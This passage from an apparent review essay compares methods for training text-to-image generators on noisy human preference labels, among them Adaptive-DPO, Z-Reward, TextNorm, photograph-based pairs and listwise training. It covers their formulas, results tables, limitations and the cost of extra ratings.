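Zhang and colleagues proposed Adaptive-DPO, which tries to identify doubtful labels individually. It relies on the common observation that neural networks first learn patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later. If a label conflicts with what a partly trained generator has learned, the label may be one of the exceptions.

The method works as follows:

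1. It keeps the current generator and running averages of earlier versions.
2. For each pair, it calculates how strongly each version favours the recorded winner.
3. It computes a contradiction score c, which is near 1 if the versions favour the recorded loser, and a variance s, which is large if they differ from one another.
4. It multiplies the two to get u = s × c, and gives the pair a weight of 1 / (1 + k × u) in training. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, k was 10.

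Another term increases the target margin for pairs with a low u. Adding it raised the ImageReward score only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.43.

The paper calls the two measures "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but both come entirely from the generator. Neither involves asking a rater the same question twice or comparing different raters' answers.

Because the measures are multiplied, a pair can keep a high weight even when the versions clearly contradict its label. With c at 0.9, the weight is 0.10 if the versions' results also vary widely (s = 1), but 0.92 if they contradict the label consistently (s = 0.01). The second weight is almost as high as for a label they agree with. A rater's slip on an easy pair would probably produce this consistent contradiction, so the formula could miss some of the clearest mistakes. In practice the two measures may often rise together.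 When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the share of flipped pairs increased with u.

The results look strong. The table gives ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts at −0.15.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

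With 30% of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO kept 79% of its original gain, compared with 32% for ordinary DPO. On two other sets of prompts, it kept 66 to 72%. It didn't need the flip rate as an input.

Even so, some of Adaptive-DPO's advantage may have little to do with label errors. With an extra 30% of labels flipped, it still beat ordinary DPO with no extra flips, which would be surprising if its only effect were to ignore bad labels. The results also depended heavily on the exact formula for the weight. Replacing u with its square root lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.21, and another variant scored 0.07, worse than ordinary DPO. On SDXL, Adaptive-DPO's lead over robust DPO was only 0.02.

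Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting the labels before training. They relabelled each pair by majority vote among the original human choice and four automatic scores. Ordinary DPO trained on these labels reached 0.32. They evaluated the results with the same four scores, which should have favoured relabelling, so Adaptive-DPO's higher score is evidence in its favour. Adaptive-DPO was also slightly faster, taking 32 hours in total compared with 35.

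### Training on score distributions

All of these methods start from a recorded winner and loser. Z-Reward, from Jin and colleagues, instead uses half-point scores from Alibaba's trained raters and learns a probability for each possible score.

A large "teacher" model writes out its reasoning about an image, then assigns a probability to each possible score. The reward is the average score, weighted by those probabilities. It can therefore distinguish an image that averages 3.8 from one that averages 4.2, whereas a model that output a single whole number might give both a 4.

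Training pulls the teacher's average towards the rater's score and increases the probability of that score. For two images with the same prompt, it also pulls the gap between the teacher's averages towards the gap between the raters' scores. If a rater gave the three-apple picture a 4 and the two-apple picture a 3, the target gap is 1, and training penalises a gap of 3. The Bradley-Terry loss would instead fall from 0.31 to 0.05 as the gap grew from 1 to 3.

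A fixed target limits the effect of a wrong label. If a rater gives a 3.5 instead of a 4, the target moves by half a point, but training doesn't push the two scores apart indefinitely. The method therefore works best when most errors are small. A rater who overlooks the missing apple and gives a 5 still sets a wrong target, and training gives that target full weight.

Most training images have only one human score, so the predicted distribution describes the model's uncertainty, not how a group of raters would split. The model could give an image a 70% probability of scoring 4 and a 30% probability of scoring 3 even if every rater would give it a 4.

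A smaller student model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities without writing out the reasoning, which reduces the output from about 750 tokens per image to one. The next table shows how often each version ranked pairs of test images in the same order as the raters' scores.

| Training | Model with 27 billion parameters | Model with 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 65.6% |
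| Ordinary fine-tuning on scores | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average score | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| The same, plus direct training on scores and gaps | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Copying the larger model's probabilities | – | 88.6% |

Training directly on scores and gaps clearly helped, especially for the smaller model. But Jin and colleagues didn't alter any labels to test how the method handles errors, so its tolerance of them is a reasonable but untested expectation.

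People also compared images from a generator fine-tuned on the student's scores with images from the original generator. On 400 prompts, the share of the fine-tuned generator's images they judged better was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share they judged worse. This is good evidence that the reward is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of score distributions, because the comparison didn't include a generator trained on another reward.

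### Comparing the prompt with altered prompts

TextNorm, the correction that Kim and colleagues proposed, leaves the reward model's training alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. It needs a set of altered prompts, such as "three dogs" and "two cats" for the prompt "two dogs". A language model writes them, guided by examples of what generators often get wrong. If r₀ is the image's score for the real prompt and r₁ to r_m are its scores for the altered ones, the corrected score is

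e^(r₀/τ) / (e^(r₀/τ) + e^(r₁/τ) + … + e^(r_m/τ))

where a smaller τ makes the result more sensitive to small differences. Suppose a reward model gives the two apple pictures these scores, and τ is 0.2:

| | "Three apples" | "Two apples" | "Four apples" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty picture with two apples | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Plain picture with three apples | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

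The original reward is higher for the pretty picture (1.5) than for the plain one (1.0). The corrected score is higher for the plain picture, because "three apples" describes it better than the alternatives do.

The correction works here because adding the same amount to an image's score for every prompt doesn't change the corrected score. If raters' preference for attractive lighting has raised an image's score equally for every prompt, the increase cancels out. TextNorm can therefore remove one kind of shared bias, which none of the previous methods can do.

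Comparing a prompt with altered versions can't make up for what the reward model hasn't learned. If the model gives all three prompts the same score, the result is one third for any picture. An altered prompt that happens to describe the image correctly, such as "apples on a plate", would also lower the score of a correct picture.

Kim and colleagues combined the corrected scores of ImageReward and PickScore. For some prompts they took the mean, and for others they also subtracted a penalty proportional to the variance between the two. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.09, so a penalty weight of 1 gives 0.51. This kind of ensemble relies on the reward models making different mistakes, so it does not correct mistakes they share.

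The table shows how often each method scored a matching image above a non-matching one on TIA2.

| Reward | Existing prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| TextNorm with both | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The gain was largest for counting, where the original rewards were weakest. It was larger still among the highest-scoring images, which matter most for selection and fine-tuning. For the top five images per counting prompt, average precision (1 if all five match the prompt) rose from 0.71 with PickScore to 0.88.

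Most of the improvement seems to have come from the ensemble. Averaged over all TIA2 prompts, PickScore alone reached 0.76, altered prompts raised this to 0.78, and adding the second reward model raised it to 0.82. Replacing the carefully altered prompts with random ones lowered the figure to 0.64. The published comparison does not include an ensemble of uncorrected scores, so it is unclear how much the two steps depend on each other. The researchers chose τ and the penalty weight using TIA2 itself, which probably inflates the results a little.

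The formula may be another reason, besides the TIA2 raters' focus on alignment, why images looked worse after reinforcement learning on these scores. If the credit for an attractive picture cancels out, the corrected score doesn't penalize the generator for making uglier ones. A developer would need a separate reward for appearance.

### Learning from real photographs

Two papers from 2026 reduce the role of human choices between generated images. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that even the winners in the Pick-a-Pic dataset often have visible faults, so a recorded preference only shows which image is less bad. They use professional photographs as winners instead. They make each loser by having a program find the most prominent part of the photograph and an old image generator redraw it, usually badly.

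Training has two stages. The first makes the generator's images more like the photographs in general, and the second applies ordinary DPO to the pairs of original and damaged photographs. The method assumes that the original photograph is always the better image and fits its caption. No one chooses between the images by hand, so misclicks can't occur, but the model-written captions can contain errors. If a photograph of two apples is captioned "three apples", the pair trains the generator to draw the wrong number.

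Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.38 on ImageReward after fine-tuning on only 512 pairs, compared with 0.33 after DPO on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs and 0.16 before fine-tuning. The corresponding scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were 1.08, 0.97 and 0.79. Eighteen people compared images for 60 prompts and preferred the new version of this larger model to both the DPO version and the original.

Human preferences still entered the process indirectly, through the choice of photographs. Chen and colleagues started with photographs from HPDv3 that had already been selected using an automatic beauty score. They kept those with above-average colourfulness, then picked the 512 with the highest PickScores. All three filters could reflect a human taste for bright, attractive pictures.

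It is also unclear whether the photographs were the main reason for the improvement. The researchers repeated the two-stage training with generated images, and the ImageReward score was 0.74 with popular images from Civitai, a website for sharing generated images, and 0.67 with images from Pick-a-Pic, compared with 0.38 with photographs. Either the training procedure matters more than the use of real images, or the automatic scores favour the look of generated ones. The photographs did better than the Pick-a-Pic images on a separate measure of technical quality, at 3.96 against 3.68.

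### Learning from a whole list

The other approach replaces pairs with lists. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, point out that Pick-a-Pic's roughly one million comparisons involve only about 59,000 different prompts. They put all the images for a prompt together, up to 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and score each with PickScore. If an image's score is r_i, its weight among N images is

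e^(r_i/τ) / (sum of the same quantity over all N images) − 1/N

If three images score 2, 1.5 and 0 and τ is 1, their weights are 0.24, 0.01 and −0.26. Training raises the first image's probability, barely changes the second's and lowers the third's. Ordinary DPO would treat the second image as a loser if its only recorded comparison was against the first. Each image has a finite target proportional to its weight, so one comparison can't widen the gap between two images without limit.

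On a standard set of prompts, this raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.81, while DPO raised it to 0.35. The full scores helped only a little, since training that used only which image was best in each list reached 0.78.

Wang and colleagues also ran GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. Their method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall score from 42% to 51% and its counting score from 37% to 46%. It raised SDXL's overall score from 55% to 59% but lowered its counting score from 43% to 40%, whereas DPO raised SDXL's counting score to 46%.

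When the researchers added random noise to the PickScores, the ImageReward score fell only from 0.81 to 0.76, and with twice as much noise to 0.70. This shows that the method tolerates random errors in the scores, but not that it tolerates errors in the votes, because the training doesn't use the votes. PickScore learned from similar votes, so random mistakes should partly average out, but any bias it learned passes to the generator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the reward model in this way.

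### Mistakes, minorities and judges

None of these methods can distinguish a mistake from a careful person's unusual preference. Suppose a prompt asks for three apples, and 80 of 100 voters choose a pretty picture with two while 20 choose a plain one with three. The 20 may have clicked on the wrong picture, or they may be the only voters who counted the apples. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so no loss function can separate them.

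| Method | What happens to a careful minority's choice | Who or what judged the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | The loss treats it as a possible flip, like any other label | Reward models |
| HPSv3's mean and spread | It widens the spread, as a mistake would | People's recorded choices |
| Adaptive-DPO | It often gets less weight | Reward models |
| Z-Reward | It becomes the target if it is the image's only score | Raters' scores, and people for the complete method |
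| TextNorm and ensembles | The correction doesn't use individual choices | Raters' labels, and three people comparing images |
| Real photographs | It counts only through the scores used as filters | Mostly reward models, plus 18 people |
| Listwise training | PickScore's verdict replaces it | Reward models and an object detector |

Zhang and colleagues state that their method is meant to suppress both careless errors and valid but niche tastes, because both lower the average score. This is defensible for a general-purpose generator, but it is a poor choice for image-text alignment when the minority of raters includes those who read the prompt carefully.

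Telling the two apart takes more information, such as several ratings per pair, the raters' reasons, or a code identifying each rater. If the same 20 people choose the correct number on prompt after prompt, their votes are clearly not slips. None of the training methods above uses rater codes, even though they are easy to include in a dataset.

The choice of judge is a particular problem for robust DPO, Adaptive-DPO and listwise training. A generator can raise a reward model's score without making better images. When Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on the winning images, it got an ImageReward score of 0.31, about twice that of ordinary DPO, yet they describe the resulting images as low in quality. Scores of this kind are also their main evidence for Adaptive-DPO.

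Scores from different papers can't be compared either. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic's test set, the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an ImageReward score of −0.15 in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 0.16 in Chen and colleagues'. The difference is nearly as large as the improvement from DPO, so we can't tell from these scores whether Adaptive-DPO works better than training on photographs.

### Better training or better ratings?

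A developer could spend the same money on ratings instead. None of the papers discussed here compares the two options. Zhang and colleagues come closest with their relabelling experiment, but its extra votes came from reward models.

For a large existing dataset, it makes sense to try a training method that tolerates label errors before collecting more ratings, because it costs far less by a rough estimate. Adaptive-DPO added about 7 hours of training on 8 graphics processors, which would probably cost less than $200 to rent. Collecting two more ratings for each of Pick-a-Pic's 959,000 pairs would cost about $96,000 at the 5 cents per task that Otani and colleagues paid. For a new set of 5,000 pairs, two more ratings each would cost only about $500, so the decision is much closer.

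Extra ratings also add information and show where people disagree, whereas a corrected loss only makes better use of the existing information.

Combining Adaptive-DPO with new ratings may work best. Adaptive-DPO ranks pairs by how doubtful their labels look, and a developer could have three new raters judge each of the 20,000 most doubtful pairs for about $3,000 in total. The raters should check the prompt's details before choosing. If they mostly reverse the old label, it was probably a mistake. If they split, the disagreement is probably genuine, and the vote share should become the label. If they confirm the old label, the generator's estimate was wrong, and giving the pair less weight would have done harm.

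The developer could use the same ratings to make the missing comparison, training one generator with ordinary DPO on the original labels, one with Adaptive-DPO, and one with ordinary DPO on the corrected labels. People would then judge which images match their prompts. The developer should also send the new raters a random sample of pairs, because the ranking can't reveal mistakes the generator has already learned to make.
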